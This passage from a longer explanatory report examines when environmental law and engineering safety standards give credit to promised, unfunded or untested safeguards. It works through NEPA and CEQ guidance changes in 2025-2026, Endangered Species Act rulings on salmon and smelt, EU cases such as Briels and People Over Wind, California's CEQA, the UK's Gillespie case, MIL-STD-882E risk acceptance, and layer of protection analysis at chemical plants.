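The guidance was most specific about money. CEQ accepted that an agency often cannot identify funds in budgets that Congress has not yet passed, so for mitigation that agencies would carry out themselves, it asked for a commitment to seek the funds. Suppose the Forest Service must clear the silt traps every spring for 20 years, using its annual budget. CEQ's rule would work like this:

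| Situation | What the Forest Service should do |
|---|---|
| It has no reason to expect a shortfall | Commit to seeking the money |
| It can reasonably foresee a shortfall at some point in the project's life | Disclose the possible shortfall and assess what happens to the stream if nobody clears the traps |
| It has disclosed and assessed the shortfall, and neither a mitigated finding nor another law depends on the traps | It may go ahead |
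| It has disclosed and assessed the shortfall, but a mitigated finding or another law does depend on the traps | It may not go ahead on the strength of disclosure alone |
| It did not disclose and assess the shortfall, and the money later runs out | Stop until it has the money or has properly assessed the shortfall |

The second row is the most useful part of the rule for anyone writing a safety case. An agency that admits a safeguard may lack funding must also describe what would happen without it, so the reader sees the risk in both cases.

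The consequences of a shortfall depend on which document the agency has written. If the Forest Service wants a mitigated finding of no significant impact but doubts that it can pay to clear the traps, it should not rely on the traps, and will probably need a full environmental impact statement, which takes longer. Once that statement describes the damage from blocked traps, NEPA does not prevent the Forest Service from building the road, even if the stream may be harmed.

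The rule also depends on what the agency thinks it can "reasonably foresee", so officials who are optimistic about their budget would have nothing to disclose. The instruction to stop doesn't help once the road is built. If the money runs out in the twelfth year, the road will still produce silt. A permit that takes effect only once the safeguard works would not solve this either, since the traps worked when the road opened. The Forest Service would need to set aside money for the later years, or have a plan to close the road.

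### The changes of 2025 and 2026

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order that had directed the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) to issue binding regulations. On 25 February, CEQ published an interim rule removing all of its NEPA regulations, effective 11 April. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final on 8 January 2026.

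The guidance lasted longer, but on 29 June 2026 CEQ withdrew 18 guidance memos issued between 1976 and 2024, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. CEQ's website now labels as withdrawn both the Forty Questions and the 2011 guidance, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Memorandum for Heads of Federal Departments and Agencies*. The labels are undated, but both documents were issued in that period, so they were probably among the 18. The Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026) reports that CEQ intends to review each withdrawn document and decide whether to update and reissue it, replace it or leave it withdrawn.

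Each agency now works from its own procedures. To help agencies write them, the chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) sent out a memorandum, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), and the *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*. CEQ warns at the top of the template that agencies should not treat any part of it as mandatory, so an agency can rewrite or omit any provision on mitigation. For reviews already under way, Scarlett advised agencies to consider following the old regulations voluntarily.

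The Department of the Interior, which manages much of the country's public land, finished its new environmental review procedures in February 2026. Its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) moved most of them out of its regulations and into a handbook so that the department could change them more quickly. A rule in the handbook resembles a promised safeguard in that the department controls later changes to it and can make them with fewer formalities.

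One of the regulations that Interior kept covers mitigation in emergencies. When there is an imminent threat to life, property or important resources, an official may act without NEPA review. The official must take account of the probable environmental consequences and "consider" steps to mitigate them, as far as is practical and within the department's authority. An official who considers mitigation and decides against it has complied. That is reasonable in a wildfire, but a later reader should not assume that the mitigation took place.

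### What still binds agencies

Some of the rules on doubtful mitigation came from NEPA itself or from the courts, and CEQ cannot withdraw those.

| Rule | Where it came from | Position after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report reasonably foreseeable adverse effects that the agency cannot avoid | NEPA, as Congress amended it in 2023 | In force |
| Discuss mitigation in reasonable detail in a full statement | *Robertson*, which relied on both NEPA and CEQ's regulations | The ruling stands, without the regulations that supported it |
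| Adopt a monitoring and enforcement programme, where applicable, for mitigation in a decision based on a full statement | CEQ's regulations | No longer in force |
| State how likely mitigation is, and report non-enforcement and delay | Question 19b | Guidance withdrawn |
| Disclose a possible shortage of money and assess the effects without the measure | The 2011 guidance | Guidance withdrawn |
| Rely on mitigation to avoid a full statement only with authority and expected resources | The 2011 guidance | Guidance withdrawn |

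The last three rules were never binding on their own, since CEQ said in 2011 that its guidance was not legally enforceable. The loss of the regulations matters more, because they required agencies to plan for monitoring and enforcement when they wrote full environmental impact statements.

The surviving law may still rule out the worst omissions. Since 2023 NEPA has expressly required agencies to ensure the professional integrity of their studies and to use reliable data. An agency would have trouble meeting that standard if it counted on rezoning that the county had already refused. An agency that issues a mitigated finding instead of a full statement has to maintain that no significant effect is reasonably foreseeable, which is hard to defend if the finding depends on traps that nobody has the money or authority to install.

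In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), however, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a review should cover and in how much detail. It also held that agencies need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. Scarlett reads the ruling as covering effects that fall outside an agency's regulatory authority or that a third party would have to initiate. On that reading, the Forest Service might not have to study the houses in the Methow Valley today, since private owners would build them under county rules. If it left them out, it would have no reason to discuss the rezoning either.

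### The case for the change and the case against

CEQ's main argument for removing its regulations was that NEPA created it to advise the President, so without the 1977 order it had no authority to bind other agencies. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had reached a similar view in 2024, although neither side had raised the point and most of the court's judges later agreed that the panel had not needed to decide it.

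Supporters also told CEQ that agencies could design better procedures for their own programmes than a central office could, and that opponents of development had used NEPA to hold up infrastructure. The Supreme Court raised similar concerns in *Seven County*, describing agencies so wary of litigation that they spent ever more time on ever longer statements. Rules about mitigation can add to this burden. If an agency must estimate how likely each measure it lists is to be carried out, opponents can dispute each estimate, and the agency may decide to list fewer measures. Commenters on the 2011 guidance warned that detailed planning would push agencies and applicants towards less comprehensive mitigation. CEQ disagreed at the time, arguing that planning would give agencies more options when circumstances changed.

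Critics told CEQ that its regulations had protected the environment since 1978 through a coordinated federal approach, and that removing them would cause considerable uncertainty. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program called some of the criteria in CEQ's April 2025 draft template unprecedented, including its advice not to seek public comment on draft procedures. Public comment matters when mitigation is doubtful because local people often know whether the county enforces its zoning.

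The legal argument also does not explain why CEQ withdrew guidance that had never bound anyone. CEQ said that many of the 18 documents were obsolete or inconsistent with current law or the administration's policy. Those reasons plainly apply to references to regulations that no longer exist, but it is less clear why they apply to the advice in Question 19b. An agency could usually follow that advice in a few sentences, and doing so helps inform the decision-maker, as NEPA still requires.

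Another change may let failed mitigation influence later decisions. In April 2026 CEQ replaced its guidance on categorical exclusions. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, agencies can now cite their past studies as evidence that a class of projects normally does no significant harm, whereas the earlier guidance required them to monitor the projects to check those studies' predictions. Some of the past studies may be mitigated findings. An agency could therefore exempt a whole class of roads from study because the plans for earlier roads included silt traps, without checking whether anyone installed them.

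## When must mitigation be binding or certain before it counts?

NEPA lets an agency approve a harmful project once it has disclosed the harm. Some other laws limit the harm, so an authority applying them must decide whether a safeguard is firm enough to count when judging whether a project stays within the limit. If it isn't, the authority must judge the project without it.

The US Endangered Species Act sets a limit of this kind. Section 7 of the Act requires every federal agency to "insure" that whatever it does, funds or permits is not likely to jeopardise a listed species or harm habitat that the government has designated as critical. If a project may cause such harm, the agency consults the Fish and Wildlife Service or the National Marine Fisheries Service. The service then writes a "biological opinion" on whether the project would break the rule. (The services' 2003 policy on conservation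 plans covers an earlier decision, which is whether to list the species at all.)

### Salmon and dams on the Columbia River

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, issued a leading decision on mitigation under section 7 in *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008). Young salmon and steelhead, a sea-going trout, swim down the Snake and Columbia rivers to the Pacific each year, and many die at the federal dams on the way. At some dams, screens steer the fish away from the turbines and into a bypass through the dam, and at others, barges carry the fish around the dam.

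In a 2000 opinion, the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that running the dams as planned would jeopardise eight species, but that hatcheries, habitat work and other measures would prevent this. A district court rejected the opinion in 2003, partly because nobody had shown that the measures outside federal control were reasonably certain to occur. In 2004 the service issued a new opinion covering ten years of operations and found no jeopardy to any of 13 species.

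The new opinion predicted significant harm to critical habitat until 2010, even with the planned mitigation, and improvement after that, largely because of removable spillway weirs and other structures that help fish pass the dams. The service said the agencies running the dams had recently installed such structures at three dams and were committed to installing them at every dam "where feasible".

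The court refused to let "even a sincere general commitment" offset certain and immediate harm without "specific and binding plans". It found a general desire to install the structures but no definite commitment of resources, and held that the three existing structures did not guarantee that more would be installed.

The court recognised that the agencies might lack the power to guarantee the work. In that case, it said, the service should leave out the improvements and count only measures that were under the agencies' control or otherwise reasonably certain to occur.

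Even a committed safeguard does not count for the period before it works. The service had also found no unacceptable damage to the habitat of one salmon population, mainly because conditions would be better by the sixth year. The court objected that these fish have short lives, so several years of bad conditions could weaken or destroy the population before the improvement arrived.

A safeguard can also be firm for some years and vague afterwards. In a 2011 ruling in the same dispute, also called *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, a district court considered a later opinion on the dams. The government had relied on mitigation to protect the fish through 2018 but had identified no specific plans for later years. An assessor who faces a similar gap should credit the safeguard only for the years the plan covers.

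### A rule that trusted the project description

In 2019 the two services added a sentence to their consultation rules, at paragraph 402.14(g)(8) of title 50 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under this sentence, measures that a project includes to avoid, minimise or offset harm "do not require any additional demonstration of binding plans" (eCFR, *Consultation Procedures*).

The services argued that they were removing a double standard. They already assumed that the harmful parts of a project, such as a dam, would go ahead as proposed, so they saw no reason to demand more proof for the parts that reduced harm, such as a fish ladder.

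That is consistent in principle, but a tight budget is more likely to cut the fish ladder than the dam, because the dam earns money for its owner and the ladder only costs money. As a backstop, the rules require an agency to reopen consultation if it changes the project in a way that causes effects the opinion didn't consider, or if the project harms more animals than the opinion allowed. However, this applies only where the agency still has some control over the project, and the harm may already have happened by then.

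The 2019 sentence stood until 30 March 2026, when a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck it down in *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2026). To "insure" something is to make it certain, and the judge held that an agency cannot do this with plans that are "merely proposed and non-binding". He restored the pre-2019 text.

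In the same order, he struck down a rule that let the services consider only harmful effects that were "reasonably certain to occur". Under the Act, harm need only be likely, which is a lower standard. An effect can therefore count against a project if it is likely, but mitigation counts in its favour only if it is binding or reasonably certain. The services complained of this double standard, which suits a law that puts the burden on the agency. Overlooking a likely harm and crediting a safeguard that is never carried out both leave the species worse off than the opinion predicted.

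Courts require less certainty about whether a measure will work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited a 1992 appeal in which judges upheld a no-jeopardy finding based on management measures whose effects were admittedly uncertain, because the measures reflected the best information available. It also quoted a 2023 decision about crediting a land-use restriction with saving water. The government did not have to identify a specific farming deal that the restriction had blocked, but it needed "solid information" that someone would otherwise have farmed the land. If no one would have farmed it, even a binding restriction would save no water.

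The restored text may not last. The services published a proposed rule in November 2025 and expected to submit the final version for publication by 31 October 2026. Ibrahim (2026), in *Endangered Species Act Evolving?*, reports that the proposal includes the provisions the judge struck down, and expects almost immediate legal challenges if it becomes final. The final rule would be the third revision in seven years, after the 2019 and 2024 revisions listed in the proposal in the Federal Register. On 17 August 2026, the eCFR still displayed the 2019 sentence, which no longer had legal force.

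A new regulation would not settle the matter in the western states, because the appeals court's rulings on binding plans interpret the Act itself. Congress could change the Act, and in March 2026 a House committee recommended a bill that, according to Ibrahim, would prohibit the services from imposing mitigation in these consultations.

### A new meadow in the Netherlands

European law puts more weight on whether the mitigation will work. The EU's Habitats Directive of 1992 protects a network of natural sites. If a project is likely to have a significant effect on one of them, the authority must carry out an "appropriate assessment". It can then approve the project only if it is sure that the project will not harm the site's integrity. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this to mean that no reasonable scientific doubt remains.

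In *Briels* (2014), the Dutch government wanted to widen a motorway near a protected site containing molinia meadow, a wet grassland. Nitrogen from the traffic would damage some of the meadow. The minister planned to improve water conditions elsewhere on the site so that new meadow could grow, and argued that the site as a whole would not suffer.

The Court of Justice held that the authority could not count the new meadow as offsetting the damage, even if it turned out larger and better than the old one. It reasoned that the benefits of creating habitat are very hard to predict with any certainty and would in any case appear only years later. Signed contracts and a full budget would not have removed the uncertainty or the delay.

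The Court also distinguished between reducing damage and making up for it. IEMA ranks mitigation in four steps (avoid, prevent, reduce and offset) and treats offsetting as a last resort. The directive makes a sharper division, because measures that prevent or reduce damage to the existing meadow can count in the appropriate assessment, but a replacement meadow is compensation. The authority can consider compensation only after concluding that the project may harm the site, and it can then approve the project only if there is no alternative and there are imperative reasons of overriding public interest.

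This approach may discourage new ideas, because a developer who gets no credit for a promising but untested measure may decide to save the money or use a familiar measure that does less good. The assessor can respond by estimating the harm without the measure, then separately describing the measure, the benefit its designers expect and the evidence that would justify credit later. The Dutch minister could still have presented the new meadow in this way, as compensation. If monitoring later showed that such meadows establish reliably, future assessors would have better grounds for predicting their benefits.

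This does not fully answer the objection, because a developer whose approval depends on the credit gains little from a separate list. But if credit were given early and the experiment failed, the protected site would suffer the damage.

### Mussels and the screening stage

A developer can avoid an appropriate assessment if the authority decides at an initial "screening" that a significant effect on the protected site is unlikely. *People Over Wind* (2018) was about whether that decision could rely on mitigation. An Irish company planned to lay a cable connecting a wind farm to the grid. Silt from the work could have reached a river with a small population of endangered pearl mussels. The company's consultants advised that no appropriate assessment was necessary, partly because the design included measures to protect the river.

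The Court of Justice ruled that authorities screening a project must ignore measures intended to avoid or reduce harm to the site. A project that needs such measures would probably have a significant effect without them, which is what screening is meant to detect. The measures can still count in the appropriate assessment, where authorities examine them fully.

The ruling conflicted with some British practice. Ricketts and colleagues had recommended drafting an environmental management plan as early as screening, so that the later assessment could focus on the effects that remained with the plan in force. For protected habitats, that approach now skips a required step. Developers can reasonably complain that the ruling forces them to commission an assessment even when the remedy is routine. The Court relaxed its position somewhat in *Eco Advocacy* (2023), holding that screening may take account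 of features that are standard for all projects of the same type, provided the developer did not include them to protect the site.

Britain kept the directive's tests in its own regulations when it left the EU. *Briels* and *People Over Wind* were decided before the end of 2020, so they continued to bind the lower courts, although the most senior courts can depart from them. *Eco Advocacy* was decided later and isn't binding, but British judges may take it into account.

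Parliament has since created an exception for England. Under the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025, a developer can pay a levy towards an "environmental delivery plan" instead of dealing separately with each harm the plan covers. Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, uses the money for measures such as new wetlands. Before approving a plan, the minister must be satisfied that the measures will materially outweigh the harm by the plan's end date, which can be up to ten years away.

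This lets houses be built before the wetlands are in place, which is close to what *Briels* ruled out. Giving the work to a public body with dedicated funding makes it more likely to happen, but the ecological benefits are no easier to predict, and wildlife could suffer for years before those benefits appear.

### When details can wait in California

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) of 1970 resembles NEPA but also requires public bodies to adopt feasible measures to reduce a project's significant effects. The state's CEQA guidelines require these measures to be "fully enforceable" through permit conditions, agreements or other legally binding instruments. The public body must also adopt a programme to monitor or report on them.

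When Los Angeles adopted a long-term plan for the city's growth, it relied on transport improvements to deal with the extra traffic but admitted that their funding was very uncertain. In *Federation of Hillside and Canyon Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2000), an appeals court found that the city had not ensured that the improvements would take place.

In California, a public body can approve a project even if a mitigation measure is not enforceable. To do so, it must admit that a significant effect will remain, find that no feasible measure would avoid it, and explain in writing why the project's benefits outweigh the harm.

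A measure can also be legally binding but have no content. In *Sundstrom v. County of Mendocino* (1988), a county allowed a developer to build a private sewage treatment plant without a full environmental report, on the grounds that the plant would have no significant effect. The permit required the developer to commission studies of the plant's effects on water and soil, and then adopt whatever mitigation they recommended.

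The condition was enforceable, since the county could have penalised a developer who skipped the studies, but the appeals court held that the county could not postpone studying the harm until after it had approved the plant. Nobody yet knew what the studies would find or whether any remedy would work, so the county had no basis for saying the effects would be insignificant. It had also left the developer to do work that was the county's responsibility, and the public would have had no chance to comment on the results.

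*Sundstrom* does not require a developer to settle every detail in advance. Under the current guidelines, a public body can leave the details of a measure until after approval if settling them earlier is impractical or infeasible. It must also do three things:

1. Commit itself to the mitigation.
2. Adopt specific performance standards that the mitigation will achieve.
3. Identify the types of action that could feasibly meet those standards and that it will consider.

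Applied to the road above the trout stream, these rules would separate acceptable wording from unacceptable wording as follows (the silt limit is invented):

| Condition | Can the details wait? |
|---|---|
| "The contractor will study the run-off and adopt any measures the study recommends" | No. It has the same fault as the condition in *Sundstrom* |
| "The contractor will submit a plan to minimise silt" | No. Almost any plan could claim to minimise silt |
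| "The contractor will use traps, ponds or matting" | No. It lists options but doesn't state what they must achieve |
| "Silt in the stream will stay below 25 milligrams a litre. The contractor will choose traps, ponds or matting, and the county must approve the design before digging starts" | Yes, if the choice depends on details not yet available and there is evidence that these methods can meet the limit |

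The evidence in the last row is essential. In *Communities for a Better Environment v. City of Richmond* (2010), the city had approved changes to an oil refinery on the condition that they cause no net increase in greenhouse gas emissions. The company had a year after approval to submit a plan, and the city supplied a list of possible measures. The appeals court rejected this arrangement, although it resembled a performance standard with options, because the measures were vague and nobody had shown that they could achieve the target.

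### Fixing the result and leaving the method open

Many engineers dislike early commitments because such commitments can make a poor design permanent. Assessors often want details that nobody can settle well until surveys are complete and a contractor has been hired. IEMA reports that its members who manage construction sites complain of "inflexible or impractical" conditions, which cause expensive delays and give environmental management a reputation for red tape.

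Consulting contractors earlier avoids some of this. Ricketts and colleagues cite IEMA research from 2008 and 2011 that found consulting the contractor to be among the most important steps for successful mitigation. If there is no contractor yet, they suggest taking professional advice from someone else in the trade.

A performance standard deals with more of the problem because it fixes the result and leaves the method open. If settling ponds prove better than traps, the contractor can switch to them without weakening the protection of the stream. The contractor needs the regulator's consent to change the silt limit, but not to change the equipment.

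Adaptive management allows the operator to change the method during a project in response to monitoring. This is sensible for a river or a wetland, where no one can predict every effect.

A plan to monitor and adjust may not oblige anyone to adjust anything. The Fish and Wildlife Service relied on such a plan when it assessed the effect of two large water projects in California on the delta smelt, a small endangered fish. If certain warning signs appeared, a group of experts would meet and could recommend changes to the pumping. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007), a federal district court found that the plan required the group to meet but did not require anyone to act on its advice. The court held that the plan was not certain enough to support a finding that the projects would not jeopardize the species.

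An adaptive plan therefore needs a trigger, a deadline for responding and a fallback if the response fails. For the road, the plan could require the contractor to improve the traps within three days of any breach of the silt limit, and to stop digging if silt was still above the limit a week later. The fallback should be something the contractor can certainly do, such as stopping work, rather than another experiment.

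The assessor can then base her credit on the fallback. If digging must stop soon after a breach, she can estimate the most silt likely to reach the stream before the work stops, without assuming that the traps work. If the plan names no fallback, she can assess only the first set of measures, and the promise to adjust them deserves no extra credit. Some projects have no good fallback. Once a reservoir has flooded a valley, for example, better monitoring cannot restore the habitat.

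### A gasworks in London

In Britain, screening under the general rules on environmental impact assessment is less strict than screening for protected habitats. A planning authority may take mitigation into account when deciding whether a project needs a full assessment, but the courts have limited how far it can do so.

The leading case is *Gillespie v First Secretary of State* (2003). A developer wanted to build housing on a contaminated former gasworks site in east London. The Secretary of State granted planning permission without an environmental impact assessment, assuming that one of the permission's conditions would deal with the contamination. That condition required the developer to investigate the contamination and agree a cleanup scheme.

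The Court of Appeal quashed the permission. Lord Justice Pill said that a decision-maker need not ignore remedial measures, and could rely on them if they were modest or plainly easy to achieve. But the extent of the contamination was still uncertain, so the Secretary of State could not treat the clean-up as though it had already succeeded. Lord Justice Laws thought the project needed an assessment unless the nature, availability and effectiveness of the measures were already "plainly established and plainly uncontroversial".

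Standard silt traps might pass this test, which would spare minor projects a long procedure. A clean-up that depends on an investigation nobody has done would fail it, for much the same reason as the studies in *Sundstrom*. The test leaves room for judgement, though, and developers and neighbours may disagree about what is uncontroversial.

*Gillespie* still allows an authority to use a condition to deal with contamination. After a proper assessment, the authority can prohibit building until it has approved a clean-up scheme and the developer has carried it out. It can use a similar condition when the safeguard depends on someone else, such as one that forbids the use of a building until the water company has laid a larger main. British planners call this a Grampian condition, after a Scottish case from the 1980s. Government guidance advises against it if there is no prospect of the work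 happening before the permission expires.

### Linking each safeguard to a legal instrument

An environmental statement, the British report on a project's effects, can contain hundreds of safeguards, but another legal instrument has to make them binding. This could be a planning condition or a section 106 agreement, which is a contract between the developer and the planning authority that normally also binds later owners of the land. For nationally significant infrastructure, it could be a requirement in the development consent order that authorises the project. Ricketts and colleagues describe the environmental management plan as a "bridge" from the assessment to these instruments.

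A register of commitments is most useful if it identifies the instrument that secures each safeguard. The Planning Inspectorate, which examines applications for major infrastructure in England and Wales, encourages applicants to prepare one. For the warehouse, part of the register might look like this:

| Safeguard | Legal instrument | Whose consent a change needs |
|---|---|---|
| No drums in the building until the sprinklers have passed a test | Planning condition | The planning authority's |
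| The owner pays for a larger water main before opening | Section 106 agreement | The planning authority's |
| Pesticide only in the north bay, up to a stated quantity | Condition of the hazardous substances consent | The authority that granted the consent |
| Weekly checks on the height of the stacks | None; it is only in the owner's management plan | Nobody's |

The last row shows that the stack checks are only a promised safeguard, which would be easy to miss in a long report. If the sprinklers won't work with high stacks, the authority should make the checks a condition before giving the sprinklers full credit.

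Listing a safeguard in a register does not make it binding. Nor does a broad condition requiring the developer to follow the environmental statement, if the statement says only that the owner "will consider" sprinklers. The assessor has to check the wording of the condition itself, because the register may overstate what the condition requires.

The register also has to cover changes. Ricketts and colleagues recommended explaining and recording every change to a safeguard, and ensuring that each change maintains or improves the environmental outcome the assessment originally identified. That is a good standard, but they made the project's environmental experts responsible for the process, and the developer usually pays those experts. Even a complete record of changes would not have stopped the owner from replacing the sprinklers with extra fire extinguishers, unless the planning authority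 had to agree first.

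## When do engineering standards count a safeguard that is not yet in place?

Engineers who write safety standards focus more on whether a safeguard has been installed and tested by the time people face the danger, while courts applying environmental law mostly ask whether the developer is bound to carry it out. The engineers still allow for unfinished safeguards, usually by giving a separate name to the level of risk hoped for once the safeguards are in place, or by requiring the project to stop until they are finished.

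### Three risk figures for one hazard

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) applies to military equipment from design to disposal. A project team rates the severity and probability of the accident each hazard could cause, and a matrix converts the two ratings into a risk level. An accident is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. The risk of a Catastrophic accident is High if its probability is Occasional or greater, Serious if it is Remote, and Medium if it is Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million.

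The standard defines three kinds of risk for the same hazard. Initial risk is the first assessment, kept as a fixed baseline. Target risk is the level the program manager plans to reach through safeguards. Event risk is the risk for a specified hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test or fielding (putting the equipment into use with military units).

Suppose the Army is buying a tall armoured truck that can roll over and kill its crew. The program manager plans to fit wider axles and an electronic stability system. With invented ratings, the hazard might develop like this:

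| Stage | The truck at that stage | Rating | Who must accept the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment (initial risk) | Original design | Catastrophic, Probable: High | The component acquisition executive, if anyone is to drive it like this |
| Plan (target risk) | Both safeguards, working as hoped | Catastrophic, Improbable: Medium | Nobody yet, because this is a forecast |
| Road test (event risk) | Wider axles only | Catastrophic, Remote: Serious | The program executive officer |
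| Fielding (event risk) | Both safeguards, but the stability system has not passed its tests | Catastrophic, Remote: Serious | The program executive officer again |
| Later use (event risk) | Both safeguards, tested | Catastrophic, Improbable: Medium | The program manager |

The severity stays the same throughout because a rollover could still kill the crew. The safeguards make one less likely.

The last column follows the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction that programs must obey. A component acquisition executive is the senior procurement official of a military service, and a program executive officer oversees a group of projects. The Air Force's program executive officers became "portfolio acquisition executives" on 4 July 2026, according to the service's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026).

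If the program manager could use the target risk at the road test, she could accept the risk herself, because the target risk is Medium and she has the authority to accept Medium risks. She would be approving her own forecast, and her superior might never learn that soldiers were driving a truck with a Serious risk. The event risk prevents this because it depends on which safeguards are on the truck that day.

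The program's hazard record, which resembles the British hazard log, makes the same distinction. It has separate entries for the safeguards the team has identified, those it has selected, and the evidence that they reduced the risk. The team must verify that each selected safeguard is in place and validate that it works.

Some safeguards can't get full credit even when they are in place. The team may rate an accident's probability as Eliminated only if the hazard is gone, which training, warnings and protective equipment can't achieve. The standard also advises against relying on these measures alone when an accident could be Catastrophic or Critical, the next level down. So a speed limit painted on the dashboard would be a poor substitute for the truck's missing stability system.

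### Why the Pentagon dropped "residual risk"

The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000), required the appropriate authority to accept the "residual mishap risk", the risk that remained after the team had implemented or exhausted every mitigation technique. A manager could accept it once, late in the project, even if people had already been using the equipment for years.

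*ESOH Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (Forbes, 2014), an Air Force presentation on environmental, safety and health risks, describes two kinds of accident that led to a change of policy. In one, crews flew test aircraft that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the test. In the other, troops used tactical vehicles in combat while the military was still modifying them to reduce a High risk of rollover. People died before managers at the appropriate level had reviewed the residual risk.

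On 7 March 2007 the Department of Defense began to require acceptance of the risk before people, equipment or the environment were exposed to a known hazard. The standard did not reflect this policy until five years later. In *MIL-STD-882E*, presented at a conference after the standard's publication, Rodriguez (2012) explained that the term "residual risk" no longer fitted the policy because it called for acceptance at only one point. The term had also encouraged teams to "close" hazards and then stop looking for ways to reduce the risk.

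Forbes adds that senior managers used to get the decision when they had few options other than to accept the risk. By then the department had paid for the equipment and military units were waiting for it. A manager who sees the event risk before the first road test can still delay the test, limit the truck's speed or pay for the stability system sooner.

Acceptance of a risk should also expire. Forbes recommends accepting a risk for the length of the event, for the time needed to install further safeguards or, if no more are planned, for the rest of the equipment's life. Gill (2012) reports that under *MIL-STD-882E* an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, way of operating and environment. Accepting the truck's risk on a dry test track would therefore not cover driving it on a mountain road.

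For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must agree as well. Forbes explains that users, unlike procurement officials, will be exposed to the danger. If the representative refuses, the event should not proceed. But the representative is a command or agency of similar rank to the official accepting the risk, so an individual user, such as a truck driver, might still have no say.

These rules are harder to apply to equipment already in service. If engineers discover a new High risk, the military can either keep using the equipment while they work on a fix or ground the whole fleet, which Gill says is generally unacceptable to the forces that need it. Under the Air Force procedure Forbes describes, the program manager has 24 hours to notify the acquisition executive and the users' representative. Unless one of them objects, the notice establishes an interim acceptance of the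 risk, typically for several days. The manager must then ask for a longer acceptance while the program finds money for safeguards and schedules them, and can later ask for extensions.

The short deadline is useful, but the procedure treats silence as acceptance, and repeated extensions could leave a promised safeguard unfinished for years. An operational commander can also accept the risk whenever an urgent mission has to go ahead, so the standard does not rule out the use of unsafe equipment.

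The 2012 edition remains in use with minor changes. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the 27 September 2023 version as the latest. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. They said that work on a new edition, 882F, needed approval from the military's standardisation council, which could instead cancel the standard and adopt a civilian one. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still refers to 882E.

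### Protective layers in a chemical plant

Chemical engineers often use layer of protection analysis to decide how much credit to give a safeguard. The method deals with one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a stuck gauge on a petrol tank and a spill that catches fire. The analyst estimates how often the cause would lead to the consequence if nothing intervened, lowers that estimate for each safeguard that qualifies as an independent protection layer, and compares the result with the company's limit for tolerable risk.

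A safeguard has to meet four conditions. GE's software manual *LOPA Workflow* attributes them to IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems. The examples below concern a high-level trip, a device that closes a tank's inlet valve when the petrol level gets too high.

| Condition | Meaning | How the trip could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | It detects this danger and can prevent this accident | It closes the wrong tank's valve |
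| Independent | It does not rely on the part whose failure started the accident, or on another credited layer | It takes its reading from the gauge that stuck |
| Dependable | It works when needed with a known probability | Nobody knows how often this type of trip fails |
| Auditable | Someone can inspect and test it | The sensor is sealed in and staff cannot test it |

Primatech, a consultancy, points out that a safeguard can qualify against one cause but not another. The trip can prevent a spill if the gauge sticks, but not if the inlet valve is jammed open, because the trip depends on that valve. Primatech adds that analysts often misjudge which safeguards qualify.

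Another manual, GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, gives the example of a vessel in which a controller keeps the liquid above a certain level. If the level falls too far, high pressure could escape and rupture equipment downstream. A low-level alarm counts as a protective layer because it has separate connections and hardware from the controller, measures the right thing, allows routine inspection and is available at least 90 percent of the time. Because the alarm cannot close a valve, the operator is also part of the layer, and the analyst has to consider whether the operator will hear the alarm and respond in time.

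Jin writes in *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* that an analyst should give no credit to a protection layer that is not independent. Jin also notes that many plants have layers that depend on each other to some extent. Giving such a layer no credit may overstate the risk, since the layer would sometimes work, but giving it full credit could hide a single fault that disables two safeguards.

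### What a failure probability leaves out

The analyst expresses a layer's dependability as its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it won't work when something calls on it. A value of 0.01 means that it would fail about once in every hundred demands. If a stuck gauge would otherwise cause a spill once every ten years, a trip with this value reduces the expected frequency to once every thousand years:

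0.1 spills a year × 0.01 = 0.001 spills a year

This value depends on maintenance. A trip may sit unused for years, so a fault can go unnoticed until the tank overfills. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) publishes guidance on suitable values and on the management systems a company needs to justify using them. An analyst who copies 0.01 from a book without checking that the owner tests the trip is giving credit for maintenance that may not happen.

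At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London in December 2005, a tank's gauge stuck and the petrol kept rising. The tank had a separate high-level switch, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and nobody had fitted one. The switch was therefore certain to fail that morning, whatever failure probability the manufacturer might have claimed for it. The petrol overflowed and exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

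After the accident, a group from industry and the regulators proposed using layer of protection analysis to decide how reliable overfill protection needed to be (Chambers and Pearson, 2011, *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*). HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* quotes the group's final report, which recommended determining the necessary reliability "before protective systems are installed". This is sensible, because an engineer has to know how reliable a trip must be before buying one. But it means that the 0.01 in an analysis may be a specification for equipment that does not exist.

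*Spotlight on Safety*, in the AIChE magazine *CEP*, confirms that analysts use the method to check safeguards "that exist or are being proposed". A planned trip and a tested one can therefore appear in the same table with the same value. The four conditions don't distinguish between them, since an engineer can show from drawings that a planned trip would be specific, independent and easy to test.

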